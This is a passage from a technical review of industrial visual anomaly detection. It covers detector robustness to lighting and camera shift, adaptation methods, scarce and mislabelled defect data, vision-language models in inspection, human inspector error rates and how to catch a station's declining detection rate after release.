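Baitieva and colleagues think PatchCore holds up better because it does not use the network's first layer, which may cause problems for RD4AD and MSFlow. Skipping that layer also makes PatchCore worse at finding small defects. How much performance drops depends on the product as well. PatchCore's PG2 fell from 67.3% to 28.8% on BTAD, a set of images from industrial inspection systems, and from 39.0% to 0.7% on the Real-IAD products, which include circuit boards and phone batteries with defects made in a laboratory.

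The experiment gave each picture its own random disturbance, whereas a dimming lamp in a factory affects every part in much the same way. Random disturbances spread out the scores of good parts, which lowers the AUROC. A uniform change may instead mostly shift the scores together, so that the existing threshold no longer separates good parts from defective ones. The random crops can also remove a defect from the picture altogether.

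The size of the change also matters, because a detector can tolerate a moderate change fairly well and fail badly under a larger one. Cao, Zhu and Pang added blur, noise, and brightness and contrast changes to MVTec AD images at the third of five standard strengths. The detector RD4AD had an AUROC of 98.6% on clean images, 94.1% after the contrast change and 90.1% after noise. Liao and colleagues used the same four disturbances at the fifth strength, and RD4AD's AUROC was 62.0% after the contrast change and 78.1% after noise.

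### Aero-engine blades

*Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces AeBAD, a dataset with real changes in lighting and camera position, which are harder to collect than simulated ones. Mechanics inspect the blades of an assembled aircraft engine with a camera inserted through a small port, and the port's position determines the angle and the light. The main part of the dataset has 521 training images of good blades against three background colours. The test images fall into four groups: the same conditions as in training, a new background, new lighting, and new camera positions that mirror the training positions. The blades are either real or full-size replicas. Their defects include breaks from foreign objects, damage from hot gas, and fine grooves at the edge, which are caused by repeated stress and can grow until the blade fractures.

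The same shift led to different errors in different detectors. PatchCore and RD4AD marked normal areas of the blades as defective, which leads to false rejects. DRAEM and another detector, NSA, missed small defects. Both train on artificial defects that software pastes into good pictures. The blades are not aligned across pictures, so many of the artificial defects land on the background, where they are easy to tell from a good blade and the detector learns little from them.

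Several detectors performed poorly on AeBAD even when conditions matched those in training. In tests by Baitieva and colleagues under matching conditions, PatchCore's AUROC was 71.9%, and CSFlow, MSFlow, SimpleNet and DRAEM scored between 59% and 64%. Under changed conditions, PatchCore's AUROC fell by only 1.6 points, but GLASS's fell by 17. The best detector, MMR, fell from 84.8% to 81.8%. Zhang and colleagues developed both MMR and AeBAD, so the comparison may favour MMR.

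The modest losses do not show that a station could keep its threshold. Baitieva and colleagues averaged the AUROCs of the three changed conditions, and the AUROC within one condition does not change when all scores rise together, as in the earlier case of overexposure.

### MVTec AD 2

Detectors now score so close to 100% on MVTec AD that their scores hardly show which is better. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with eight types of product and more than 8,000 images. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and products whose good examples vary a lot. The training images show only good parts, and some test images have lighting that the training images lack.

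The main measure, AU-PRO, scores how well a detector marks the area of each defect. At each threshold, the share of a defect's area that the detector marks is averaged over all defects, so a small pit counts as much as a large stain. This average is plotted against the share of good pixels wrongly marked. AU-PRO is the area under the curve up to a chosen limit on that share, usually 30%, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 100%. Marking pixels at random would give 15% with a 30% limit. Heckler-Kram and colleagues consider 30% too lenient for industry and also use a limit of 5%, where random marking gives 2.5%.

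When the dataset came out in 2025, the best existing detectors averaged below 60%. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, cite a fall in PatchCore's AU-PRO from 92.7% on MVTec AD to 53.8% on the new dataset, but warn that the gap reflects harder products and defects as well as changed lighting. In their own tests in August 2026, SubspaceAD did best, with an AU-PRO of 61.3%.

MVTec, the machine-vision company that published the dataset, keeps the correct answers for two of the test sets secret and scores researchers' results on its server. One of these two sets mixes lighting conditions. *Reproducing INP-Former*, from November 2026, lists server scores for three detectors, all with the 5% limit.

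| Detector | Image width in pixels | AU-PRO, secret set | AU-PRO, secret set with mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 512 | 41.9 | 35.8 |
| EfficientAD-S | 512 | 40.0 | 25.3 |
| INP-Former, one prototype | 392 | 37.1 | 34.0 |
| INP-Former, six prototypes | 392 | 34.5 | 28.5 |

PatchCore, the oldest of the three, has the highest scores, although the differences in image size and training make the ranking uncertain. EfficientAD-S nearly matches it on the first set but is 10 points behind under mixed lighting.

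INP-Former summarizes the normal appearance of each test image in a few descriptions, called prototypes, and tries to rebuild the image's features from them. It treats areas that it rebuilds badly as defective. On the public test images, the standard version with six prototypes reached an AUROC of 63.4%, against 99.7% on MVTec AD, although taking the prototypes from the same image as the defect might be expected to help it cope with new lighting. The next table gives the scores under regular lighting, in percent, and the change in percentage points under five other lighting conditions.

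| Lighting | AUROC, one prototype | AUROC, six prototypes | AU-PRO (5% limit), one prototype | AU-PRO (5% limit), six prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 69.7 | 68.2 | 34.4 | 32.8 |
| Overexposed | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Underexposed | −2.6 | −4.0 | −3.1 | −4.7 |
| Shift 1 | −5.1 | −1.7 | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Shift 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −3.4 |
| Shift 3 | −6.7 | −2.5 | −1.4 | −5.9 |

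The shift numbers refer to different lighting changes in different products, and the figures for shifts 2 and 3 leave out one product. With so few good images per condition, small differences mean little. Still, six prototypes mostly preserve AUROC better and one prototype preserves AU-PRO better, so a factory would have to choose a measure before calling either version more robust.

Lighting explains only a small part of the drop in AUROC. Even under regular lighting, the standard version scores 31 points below its AUROC on MVTec AD, which suggests that the harder products cause most of the drop. The AUROC for all lighting conditions together is 63.4%, lower than for any single condition. This would be expected if each lighting condition shifts the scores by a different amount, and it means that one threshold for all conditions does worse than a separate threshold for each.

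### Training for change and adapting to it

To prepare a detector for changed conditions, Cao, Zhu and Pang trained RD4AD on altered copies of each good image and penalized it for representing the copies differently from the original. During inspection, their method also blends the statistics of a random good training image into each new image. At the third disturbance strength, the method raised the AUROC from 90.1% to 94.1% under noise and from 94.1% to 97.5% under the contrast change. It lowered the AUROC by about half a point on clean images and one point under blur.

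Training a detector on altered images works best for changes that someone anticipated. Liao and colleagues compared one such method with others, including their own. It had the highest AUROC under changed contrast, which they attributed to the automatic contrast adjustment among its training alterations. Their own method did better under noise, blur and changed brightness.

Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the detector after conditions change, using images from the new conditions. RoDA, a method that Liao and colleagues propose, keeps the memory of good patches fixed. It pairs patches from the new images with stored patches, then adjusts a small set of the network's parameters to bring the pairs closer together. The new images need no labels. Liao and colleagues used 20% of the disturbed test images for adaptation and the rest for testing. Averaged over the four disturbances, PatchCore's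 AUROC on MVTec AD rose from 81.1% to 91.3%, compared with 98.8% on clean images. On Real-IAD it rose from 62.3% to 71.0%, still far below the clean score of 90.4%.

Adaptation can also make a detector worse. TTAC, a method designed for ordinary image classification, lowered PatchCore's average on MVTec AD from 81.1% to 63.6%. Liao and colleagues attribute the drop to TTAC's assumption that the features follow a simple bell-shaped distribution.

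### SPARC and ShiftSplit-AD

Two methods from August 2026 leave the neural network untouched and correct its output. SPARC, by Han and colleagues, needs two to eight images of parts from the new lot that a person has confirmed to be good. For each position in the image, it works out in which directions the features of these parts differ from one another. Eight images give at most seven such directions. SPARC treats all of them as harmless variation and removes them from the stored patches and from every new image. If *f* is the feature list of a patch, *μ* the average over the confirmed parts at that position and *V* a matrix whose columns are the directions, the corrected list is

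*f*′ = *f* − *VV*ᵀ(*f* − *μ*).

In the two-number example, suppose the confirmed parts differ only in brightness. SPARC then sets every patch to the same brightness, so the scores depend only on roughness. The scratches again score 2.0 and 4.0, the good parts score at most 1.0, and the old threshold of 1.5 works under the new lamp. But the dark pit differs from good metal only in brightness, so it scores 0 and the detector misses it.

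On MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD, SPARC raised the AUROC of seven detectors by 13.8 points on average. PatchCore gained 14.8 points on MVTec AD 2 but only 2.2 on AeBAD, whose blades are not aligned. Han and colleagues say that SPARC requires aligned images because it works position by position. On two datasets without deliberate changes, its effects were small and mixed.

The test also somewhat overstated the gains in AUROC because the confirmed images came from the same pool as the test images, and MVTec AD 2 shows the same objects under several lights. When Han and colleagues removed every picture of an object used for calibration, the gains shrank but remained positive for most detectors.

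ShiftSplit-AD needs no images from the new lot. Muhamath reasoned that a lighting change affects most of a picture while a defect affects a few patches. His method subtracts the closest stored patch from each patch, leaving a table of differences with one row per patch. It splits this table into a pattern that many patches share and a remainder concentrated in a few rows, and scores only the remainder. On the noisy bottles, the threshold set for 5% false rejects again rejected 5% of the good bottles, though Muhamath had used bottles to tune the method.

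On AeBAD, the AUROC rose from 67.8% to 72.9%. It rose by 10 to 13 points for three of the four defect types but fell from 88.9% to 78.0% for blades broken by a foreign object. On four MVTec AD products with no shift, it fell from 98.9% to 91.3%.

These losses arise because defects also form shared patterns. Muhamath counted how many independent patterns account for 90% of the differences in an image. The average was 48 for good bottles with noise and 43 for bottles with real defects, so by this measure defects are at least as much a shared pattern as noise. He advises against using the method by default.

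### When the change is itself a defect

An adapting detector may learn to treat a new defect as normal. If a worn tool left a faint scratch, (12, 3), on every part, PatchCore would score each part 2.0 and reject the whole lot. A method that shifts the average of the new images back to the memory would lower the score to 0, and every part would pass. A detector cannot distinguish a fault on every part from a harmless new finish using images alone, because both change the parts' appearance consistently.

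In one batch with 376 defective patches, Liao and colleagues found that their method paired 176 of them with good patches in the memory. Adding altered copies of the new images cut this to 61. Their test was harder than factory conditions in one way, because nearly three quarters of the MVTec AD test images show defects, while a normal line might have one defective part in 10,000. It was easier in another, because the defects in that dataset vary from part to part, whereas a worn tool repeats the same defect.

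SPARC is less prone to this failure. It removes only the directions in which the confirmed parts differ, so a scratch that is identical on all of them would still raise the score. For the same reason, a perfectly uniform lighting change can remain after the correction. Han and colleagues replaced some of the eight confirmed images with images of defective parts. AUROC still improved on average with up to three replacements, but the ability to locate defects began to decline after fewer replacements.

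Continuous adaptation may be riskier. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a detector that keeps adjusting as images arrive, including images from successive production batches. If a tool wears slowly, each batch differs only a little from the last, and such a detector could adapt to the growing damage without ever producing a high score. A factory can reduce the risk by adapting the detector only to parts that another method, such as a gauge or a microscope, has shown to be good, and by testing it on known defective parts afterwards.

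## Rare defects and scarce, unreliable labels

A detector can also fail when nothing on the production line has changed. Its training images may not include the defects that appear later, or people may have labelled some images wrongly. Good factories are especially likely to lack examples of defects because they make so few defective parts.

### Why good factories have few examples

At a defect rate of 100 ppm, a line has to make ten million parts to produce 1,000 defective ones. A type of defect that accounts for 1% of these appears in only one part per million. The factory also has to set aside some of its defective parts for testing.

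*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* gives further reasons why labeled defects are scarce. Checks earlier in production remove many defective parts before they reach the camera, so the end of the line is one of the hardest places to collect them. Some labels require skilled staff, special equipment or a test that destroys the part, which a factory can afford for only a few parts. Engineers can damage parts on purpose, but artificial damage may not look like natural damage, and it covers only the types of defect they already know about. Once a station is running, re-inspection provides more labels, but only for parts the station has flagged.

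The same work used simulated data to estimate how many defective examples a factory needs. It compared 14 detectors on simulated parts, each represented by a list of two or ten numbers. With fewer than 20 defective examples, methods that ignore labels did best. With around 30 to 50, methods that learn from labels improved sharply. Adding defect-free examples made little difference in most cases. A photograph contains far more than ten numbers, and a real product may have dozens of defect types, so a factory probably needs many more defective examples than the simulation suggests.

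### Defects absent from the training set

A classifier learns whatever separates the good images in its training set from the defective ones. If all the defects in that set are cracks and misplaced wires, the classifier may score a burned part as good because it has had no training on burns.

VAD, Valeo's dataset of piezo element images, was designed to expose models' weakness on defect types absent from their training data. Its test set includes 165 images of these rare defects, such as a burned solder dot, a burned wire or an extra wire. *Supervised Anomaly Detection for Complex Industrial Images* trained a standard image classifier with 1,000 defective images. The classifier separated familiar defects from good parts fairly well but gave unfamiliar defects low anomaly scores. PatchCore, trained only on good parts, could detect unfamiliar defects, but its scores for good and defective parts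 overlapped heavily.

A classifier can also learn the wrong cue. For *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025) photographed 46 worn components from two car gearboxes and labelled 15,588 image patches as good or defective. They scored several networks by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of rejections that are correct. When they split the patches randomly into training and test sets, every fully trained network scored above 96%. When they tested on a category of component absent from training, such as synchronizer collars, the average scores fell to between 63% and 71%.

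Most components in the dataset had either mostly good or mostly defective patches, so Bauer and colleagues suspect that the networks partly learned to recognize the component instead of the wear on it. They added a training objective that pushed the network to represent all defective patches similarly, whatever component they came from. This raised one network's score on new components from about 71% to 76%, still below the 96% that an engineer would have expected from the random split alone.

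### Structural and logical defects

One-class detectors largely avoid the problem of unfamiliar defects. For example, a burn differs from the good patches in PatchCore's memory even if no one has photographed a burn before. The main weakness of these detectors is logical defects, in which a component is missing, misplaced or misshapen, rather than structural defects such as cracks.

On the piezo part, a crack or a burned area under a solder dot is a structural defect. A wire that is missing, lies off its solder dot or is bent too far is a logical defect.

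PatchCore compares each patch of a part with the closest good patch in memory and scores the part by the largest distance it finds. If a wire is missing, the camera photographs the bare piezo surface underneath. The memory holds many patches of bare piezo from elsewhere on good parts, so the patches where the wire should be score close to zero. The only trace of the defect may be at the solder dot, where the wire should be attached. If that patch also has a close match, the part scores no higher than a good one, and no threshold can flag it without also flagging good parts.

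In the main comparison by Baitieva and colleagues, the best detector on each of the five datasets without logical defects reached an AUROC of at least 93.2%. On the three datasets with logical defects, the best scores were 88.0% for VAD, 86.5% for a selection of products from VIADUCT, and 84.3% for MVTec LOCO. Logical defects may not explain the whole gap, because the datasets differ in other ways. The best detector reached only 84.8% on the aero-engine blades in AeBAD, which have no logical defects.

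Some detectors include a component for logical defects. EfficientAD's is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then rebuilds an image, which helps the detector capture how the whole part fits together. In the 2024 tests on VAD, EfficientAD rejected 44.5% of good parts while detecting 95% of defective ones, compared with 60.4% for PatchCore. Baitieva and colleagues left EfficientAD out of their benchmark because it is patented. They conclude that no freely available model detects logical defects well enough for production.

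### Results on VAD

VAD is a hard test because its images come from a real production line and show more than 20 types of defect, many of them subtle. Baitieva and colleagues tested eight one-class detectors on it. They also tested DevNet and DRA, the two classifiers from the earlier comparison of AUROC and PG2, whose training data included all 1,000 defective images. The table gives the results in percent, ordered by PG2.

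| Method | Trains on real defects | AUROC | PG2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR | no | 87.6 | 27.6 |
| MSFlow | no | 84.4 | 26.6 |
| DRA | yes | 88.6 | 21.3 |
| RD4AD | no | 84.7 | 20.1 |
| CSFlow | no | 82.2 | 17.1 |
| PatchCore | no | 88.0 | 16.5 |
| DevNet | yes | 89.0 | 12.5 |
| GLASS | no | 79.2 | 10.3 |
| SimpleNet | no | 69.7 | 5.3 |
| DRAEM | no | 57.7 | 1.8 |

At a detection rate of 98%, MMR would reject 72% of good parts, PatchCore 83.5% and DevNet 87.5%. MMR had the best PG2, the share of good parts accepted at that detection rate. DRAEM did about as well as random scores, which give a PG2 of 2%. With images of 512 by 512 pixels instead of 256 by 256, the best PG2 of any one-class detector was still only 24.3%.

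### Why 1,000 defective images helped so little

Under PG2, at most 20 of the 1,000 defective parts in VAD's test set may pass. A classifier that caught all 835 familiar defects would still have to catch at least 145 of the 165 unfamiliar ones. If it scores the unfamiliar ones low, the threshold has to drop until it catches enough of them, and many good parts then score above the threshold too.

The design of the two methods probably matters as well. Baitieva and colleagues point out that some methods of this kind generate artificial defects to train on alongside the real ones, which may not resemble the defects in the test. They also suspect that developers tuned the methods too closely to MVTec AD. DRA and DevNet originally rotated their training images at random, and *Supervised Anomaly Detection for Complex Industrial Images* reports that removing the rotation drastically improved both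 on VAD. This makes sense because the position of a wire determines whether the part is good.

The plain classifier made much better use of the same defective images than DevNet and DRA did. The next table gives results from the 2024 tests, in percent. The last column is the share of good parts rejected at a 95% detection rate, a more lenient requirement than the 98% used for PG2.

| Method | Defective training images | AUROC | Good parts rejected |
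|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0 | 88.3 | 60.4 |
| DevNet | 100 | 73.1 | 88.3 |
| DevNet | 1,000 | 86.9 | 66.6 |
| DRA | 100 | 78.9 | 74.6 |
| DRA | 1,000 | 87.4 | 60.9 |
| Plain classifier | 100 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Plain classifier | 1,000 | 95.0 | 32.8 |
| SegAD | 100 | 92.7 | 36.8 |
| SegAD with plain classifier | 1,000 | 96.5 | 16.4 |

With 1,000 defective images, the plain classifier rejected about half as many good parts as PatchCore did. With 100, or roughly five for each type of defect, it did much worse than PatchCore, and many factories are closer to this case.

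SegAD, a method from the same work, combines both kinds of detector. It divides the image into seven regions, such as the wires, the solder dots and the edge of the piezo. One or more one-class detectors score the image, and SegAD summarizes their scores for each region. A second model, trained on good and defective parts, turns these summaries, and optionally the plain classifier's score, into a final score. A moderate score on the wires can then count for more than a high score in a noisy region. When SegAD combined PatchCore with the plain classifier, unfamiliar defects scored about as high as familiar ones. The method works well on VAD partly because the part always sits in the same place, so one region map fits every image.

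Labelled defects can also help a detector that does not train on them. Baitieva and colleagues set aside a tenth of VAD's training images, both good and defective, and used them to decide when to stop training. SimpleNet stopped after 12 passes through the data instead of 160, and its AUROC rose from 68.4% to 82.5%. RD4AD and CSFlow gained two to three percentage points of AUROC. A factory with only a few dozen defective images might therefore gain more by using them to tune a one-class detector than by training a classifier on them.

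### Synthetic defects

When real defects are scarce, a factory can generate artificial ones. DRAEM adds textures from unrelated pictures to images of good parts. GLASS creates defects in both the images and the network's features, and SimpleNet adds random noise to the features. On VAD, these three had the lowest AUROCs of the eight one-class detectors. They did better on some simpler products: GLASS had the highest PG2 of the eight on pills, and SimpleNet had the highest on the VIADUCT products.

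Artificial defects can be useful without looking real, but they have to affect the detector the way real ones do. *Supervised Anomaly Detection for Complex Industrial Images* tested this by training SegAD with only artificial defects, made by blurring areas of good images or drawing grey rectangles on them. Adding SegAD raised PatchCore's AUROC from 88.3% to 89.7% and RD4AD's from 84.5% to 87.5%. With EfficientAD, however, the AUROC fell from 89.1% to 85.6%, and with the threshold set to detect 95% of defects, the combination rejected every good part. EfficientAD responded very differently to the rectangles than to real defects, so SegAD learned the wrong pattern.

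Newer methods create synthetic defects with diffusion models, which can generate images from text descriptions. In *SynSur* (Kühn, 2026), a vision-language model describes a defect, and a diffusion model adapted to the product paints it into a chosen area of an image. The system then discards poor results and labels the rest automatically. The tests used three detectors and covered pits on ball screw drives and scratches from a second dataset. Detectors trained only on synthetic defects performed worse than those trained on real ones. Adding synthetic images to the full set of real ones helped in some configurations. Adding them to a small set of real images helped more, closing much of the performance gap with the full set.

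*Accelerating New Product Introduction for Visual Quality Inspection* (2026) addresses the inspection of new products that have no defective examples yet. Its method learns what a defect looks like on an existing product and adds it to images of the new one. The paper reports substantial gains, but its dataset is private, so outsiders cannot check how closely the artificial defects match the real ones that later appear on the new product.

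Synthetic defects help least with logical defects. Most methods paste or paint a flaw onto a good surface, which cannot produce a wire of the wrong shape. Baitieva and colleagues note that generating a realistic logical defect requires understanding the rules the part has to follow. Someone also has to choose which types of defect to generate, so a type that nobody expects will be missing from the synthetic images too.

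### Vision-language models without training

A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with text. CLIP, an early and widely used one, measures how well a picture matches a sentence. In zero-shot detection, an inspector uses such a model to check whether a photograph is closer to "image of an item with problems" or "image of an item without problems", without training the model on the part. This would solve the shortage of examples if it were accurate enough.

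In *GenAU*, Zhou, Rehm and colleagues (2026) built one model that detects a defect, locates it, names its type and describes it. On VisA and Real-IAD, two public sets of industrial images, it was the best of the CLIP-based zero-shot methods at deciding whether an image shows a defect, but slightly worse than specialized methods at locating the defect. Zhou and colleagues also found that adding the ability to name and describe defects made detecting and locating them somewhat less accurate.

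*A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) describes three weaknesses of general vision-language models in inspection. Most shrink an image to 224 or 336 pixels across before analysing it, which can erase small defects. Their fluent reports can contain wrong maintenance codes or cite procedures that do not exist. They also lack information about the particular defect types that matter at a site, so their detection rate for any one type is unreliable.

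The hardest public test of these models, *Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025), uses retail goods, not factory parts. It contains 238,421 images of 48,376 products, taken in Amazon's warehouses. People labelled about 100,000 of the images, and 29,316 of those show a defect such as a hole, a crushed box, a spill or a missing item. Most products appear only a few times, in random positions, and each test image comes with at most three reference pictures of the same product. The reference pictures mostly show undamaged items, but this isn't guaranteed.

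Among methods not trained on Kaputt's labelled images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general vision-language model, had the highest AUROC, 56.96%, when given five example defects. CLIP reached 56.05%, and PatchCore, which used the reference pictures, reached 54.69%. CLIP sometimes mistook text printed on a package for a sign of a defect. The larger models caught gross damage but missed subtle defects. PatchCore flagged harmless differences, such as a package facing the other way.

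A classifier trained on the labelled images reached 94.27%. At a false-reject rate of 1%, it caught 59% of the defects. It struggled with spills, which are rare, and with missing items, a logical defect that can be hard to notice without knowing how many the package should contain. When only 1% of the training images showed defects, a classifier's AUROC fell to 74.4%. Adding reference pictures lowered the score further, to 63.2%.

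A factory camera photographs one known part in a fixed position, and engineers can collect hundreds of defect-free examples. Kaputt's results are therefore weak evidence of how PatchCore performs on a normal production line. They are more relevant to a workshop that handles many products in small numbers, such as the gearbox-parts workshop Bauer and colleagues had in mind. The two general vision-language models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Pixtral, date from 2024, and Claude received images shrunk to 512 pixels. Current models are much stronger, so Kaputt's scores are a poor guide to how they would do.

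### How often human inspectors are wrong

Every label comes from a person or from a test that a person chose, and inspectors make many errors. Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015) describes a study at Sandia National Laboratories in which 82 inspectors looked for eight types of defect in 140 precision parts of the kind used in nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, not much more than the industry average of 80%. They also rejected 35% of the good parts, which is unusually high. See tried using the inspectors' confidence ratings to decide which parts to inspect again, but this was not an effective way to improve accuracy.

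Valeo's engineers trace the figure of 25% missed defects, cited at the start, to an experiment by Colin Drury and Murray Sinclair. In *Human and machine performance in an inspection task* (1983), inspectors and a prototype machine examined the same 162 metal cylinders. The inspectors did significantly better. The machine found most of the faults but was less consistent at deciding which were serious enough for rejection. People can also make mistakes both in finding a mark and in judging it.

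*Task complexity in visual inspection* (1986) reports an experiment in which people searched much less well when they had more types of defect to look for, from two to six. The 18 professional inspectors did not perform significantly differently from the 48 students. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes a fault rate effect, in which inspectors catch a smaller share of defects when defects are rarer. Stallard's model of how people inspect metal castings gives a missed defect rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 35%, or 30% and 18% under the best conditions. These estimates are based partly on expert opinion, so they carry less weight than See's measurements.

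Suppose inspectors with the error rates that See measured label 10,000 images, 100 of which show defective parts. They would label 85 of the defective parts and 3,465 of the good parts as defective, so only 2.4% of the images labeled defective would show a real defect. Of the 6,450 images labeled good, 15, or 0.23%, would show defective parts. If the inspectors falsely rejected only 1% of good parts, 46% of the images labeled defective would show a real defect. Inspectors' errors can therefore do much more harm to a classifier, which needs examples of defects, than to a one-class detector.

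Asking several people to label each image helps if their errors are independent. If each of three people is wrong 15% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. Kaputt's labels came from such a vote, and Höfer and colleagues still found wrong ones. In some images, a mark could be either a crack or a reflection, which more voters cannot settle. In others, annotators overlooked subtle defects, or it was unclear whether a visible difference counted as a defect. Höfer and colleagues tested whether the remaining errors affected their results and concluded that they did not.

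Bauer and colleagues used their own models to find wrong labels. They repeatedly trained a model on some of the gearbox images, used it to predict labels for the rest, and checked each image where the prediction and the label disagreed. Disagreements fell from 1,161 to 390. They then reviewed 635 images for which the model's predictions were uncertain and changed 106 of the labels. A wrong label that the model predicted with high confidence would have escaped both reviews. Bauer and colleagues also warn that many parts are borderline and that people might judge them differently. For such parts, a written limit such as Bosch's 18 pixels on the sealing line gives more consistent labels than individual judgement.

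### Defective parts among the "good" training images

A one-class detector relies on training images that show only good parts. For 15 products from VAD, VIADUCT and the pill dataset, Baitieva and colleagues replaced 4%, 8% or 16% of these images with images of defective parts. The table gives the average AUROC in percent.

| Detector | No defects | 4% | 8% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 89.2 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 84.7 |
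| RD4AD | 87.5 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| MSFlow | 87.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 81.9 |
| MMR | 86.5 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| CSFlow | 85.3 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| SimpleNet | 80.4 | 76.2 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| DRAEM | 74.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| InReaCh | 71.6 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 78.5 |

SimpleNet lost nearly 12 points, while PatchCore lost 4.5. PatchCore's PG2 fell further, from 37.0% to 26.8%, so at 98% detection it would reject 73% of good parts instead of 63%. InReaCh, which tries to discard defective images during training, did better on the contaminated sets than on the clean one, but its AUROC was lower than PatchCore's at every contamination level.

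The two-number example from the previous section shows how defects in the training images can cause the station to pass defective parts. The memory holds the good patches (10, 1) and (12, 1), the threshold is 1.5, and a faint scratch at (12, 3) scores 2.0. If one training image contains that scratch and PatchCore stores the patch, every similar scratch scores 0 and passes. The station still rejects the deep scratch at (12, 5), whose score drops from 4.0 to 2.0. PatchCore is likely to store such a patch because its selection rule preserves rare patches, whether good or defective.

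With 4% contamination, almost all the detectors also caught a larger share of defective parts when their thresholds were set to reject 2% of good parts, a result that Baitieva and colleagues could not explain. PatchCore's share rose from 56.9% to 87.1%. Together with its AUROC of 87.3%, this implies that the remaining 13% of defective parts scored, on average, below at least 85% of the good ones. Defects that resembled the contaminated training images would score this low, but that does not explain why the other defects became easier to catch. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

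Contamination of 4% is far higher than a mature line would produce. At a defect rate of 100 ppm, a random set of 2,000 parts has about a one in five chance of containing any defective parts, whereas 4% contamination would mean 80. Inspectors with the error rates that See measured would leave 4% contamination only if about 15% of the parts were defective before inspection. Defect rates that high are more plausible while a process is new and unstable, which is also when a factory is likely to collect its first training images.

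A low average rate can still hide a serious problem, because one stored image may be enough to make PatchCore miss a particular defect. Defects also aren't always scattered at random. If a worn tool scratches every part on the day the factory takes its training pictures, the detector can learn the scratch as normal, just as an adapting detector can. Checks with a gauge or microscope help here too, and taking parts from several production days makes it less likely that one day's fault affects them all.

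## Detecting decline after release, and retraining

An inspection station that begins to miss defects can appear to work normally for months, because usually nobody checks the parts it accepts. People do check the parts it rejects, so they soon notice false rejects.

### Why escapes leave no record

Suppose a line makes a million parts, of which 100 (100 ppm) are defective. The station catches 80 of the defective parts and rejects 1% of the good ones. Re-inspection of all 10,079 rejected parts confirms the 80 defects. The factory's records include only the defects that the station caught, so the observed detection rate is 80 out of 80, or 100%, although the true rate is 80%.

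The number of confirmed defects per million parts is the defect prevalence multiplied by the detection rate, so checking rejected parts more carefully would not show whether detection has declined. A count of 80 could mean a prevalence of 80 ppm with perfect detection, 100 ppm with 80% detection, or 160 ppm with 50% detection.

The factory could audit a random sample of accepted parts, but when defects are rare the sample has to be very large. If auditors examine 10,000 of the 989,921 accepted parts, each of the 20 escapes has about a 1% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the audit finds none of them is (1 − 0.0101)²⁰, or 82%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditors would have to examine about 138,000 parts and recognize the defect when they saw it.

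Steiner, Lu and Mackay (2016), in *Assessing binary measurement systems and inspection protocols utilizing follow-up data*, describe an electronics plant where a pass/fail station screens components before an expensive assembly step. The control plan allowed each component one attempt, but operators retested failed components and shipped those that passed the second time. They would not have considered retesting a component that had passed. This habit, which Steiner and colleagues have also seen in the car industry, gives each defective component two chances to pass. A component with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has a 9.75% chance of passing at least one of two.

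Unlike many plants, that plant had an error-free test after assembly that showed which shipped components were defective. Even so, under the one-attempt rule, its production data were not enough to estimate the station's error rates. Each component either passed and was good, passed and was defective, or failed. The shares of these three outcomes add up to 100%, so they give only two independent numbers for three unknowns: the prevalence of defects, the detection rate and the false-reject rate. Steiner and colleagues show that running some of the failed components through the station again provides the missing information.

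Without an error-free test, engineers can estimate a station's error rates by running the same parts through it many times. Danila, Steiner and MacKay (2010), in *Assessment of a Binary Measurement System in Current Use*, treat a part as good if it usually passes and defective if it usually fails, then count the results that differ as errors. A random sample may contain no defective parts. If 5% of parts are defective, a sample of 50 will contain none 8% of the time, and at 100 ppm a sample of 1,000 will contain none about 90% of the time. Danila and colleagues therefore recommend sampling the passed and failed parts separately, which puts more defective parts in the study.

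Estimating a station's detection rate by sending the defects it caught through again assumes that its errors on repeated runs are independent, and this assumption can easily fail for a camera. Suppose a station catches 80 of 100 defective parts, and the factory sends those 80 through again. If the station misses any defective part one time in five at random, about 16 will now pass, and the factory will correctly estimate a detection rate of 80%. If the station instead always catches these 80 and always misses the other 20, perhaps because their cracks lie in a reflection, it will reject all 80 again, and the factory will wrongly estimate a rate of 100%.

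Severn, Steiner and MacKay, in *Assessing a binary measurement system*, relax this assumption by giving each part its own error rate. Their plan starts from recent inspection history and then measures a sample of failed parts several times. Severn (2017), in *Assessing Binary Measurement Systems Using Targeted Verification with a Gold Standard*, uses earlier measurements to choose which parts to send to an error-free test. The thesis reports that this is much more efficient than verifying every part and much more reliable than using no error-free test.

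A factory can apply the same idea to accepted parts by auditing those with the highest defect scores. If ten of the 20 escapes scored in the top 1% of accepted parts, auditing those parts, about 9,900 in all, would find all ten if the auditors recognize them. A random audit of the same size would find 0.2 escapes on average. Neither audit is likely to find a defect that left no trace in the image.

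### How long a decline takes to show

When defects are rare, a decline in the station's detection rate shows up only slowly in the number of caught defects that re-inspection confirms. A line that makes 10,000 parts a day at a defect rate of 100 ppm produces one defective part a day on average. The station catches an average of 0.99 defects a day at a detection rate of 99%, and 0.90 at 90%. The difference is 0.09 defects a day, while the count over *n* days varies at random by roughly the square root of its average.

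Suppose the factory accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the decline. It then needs enough days for the difference to exceed the random variation:

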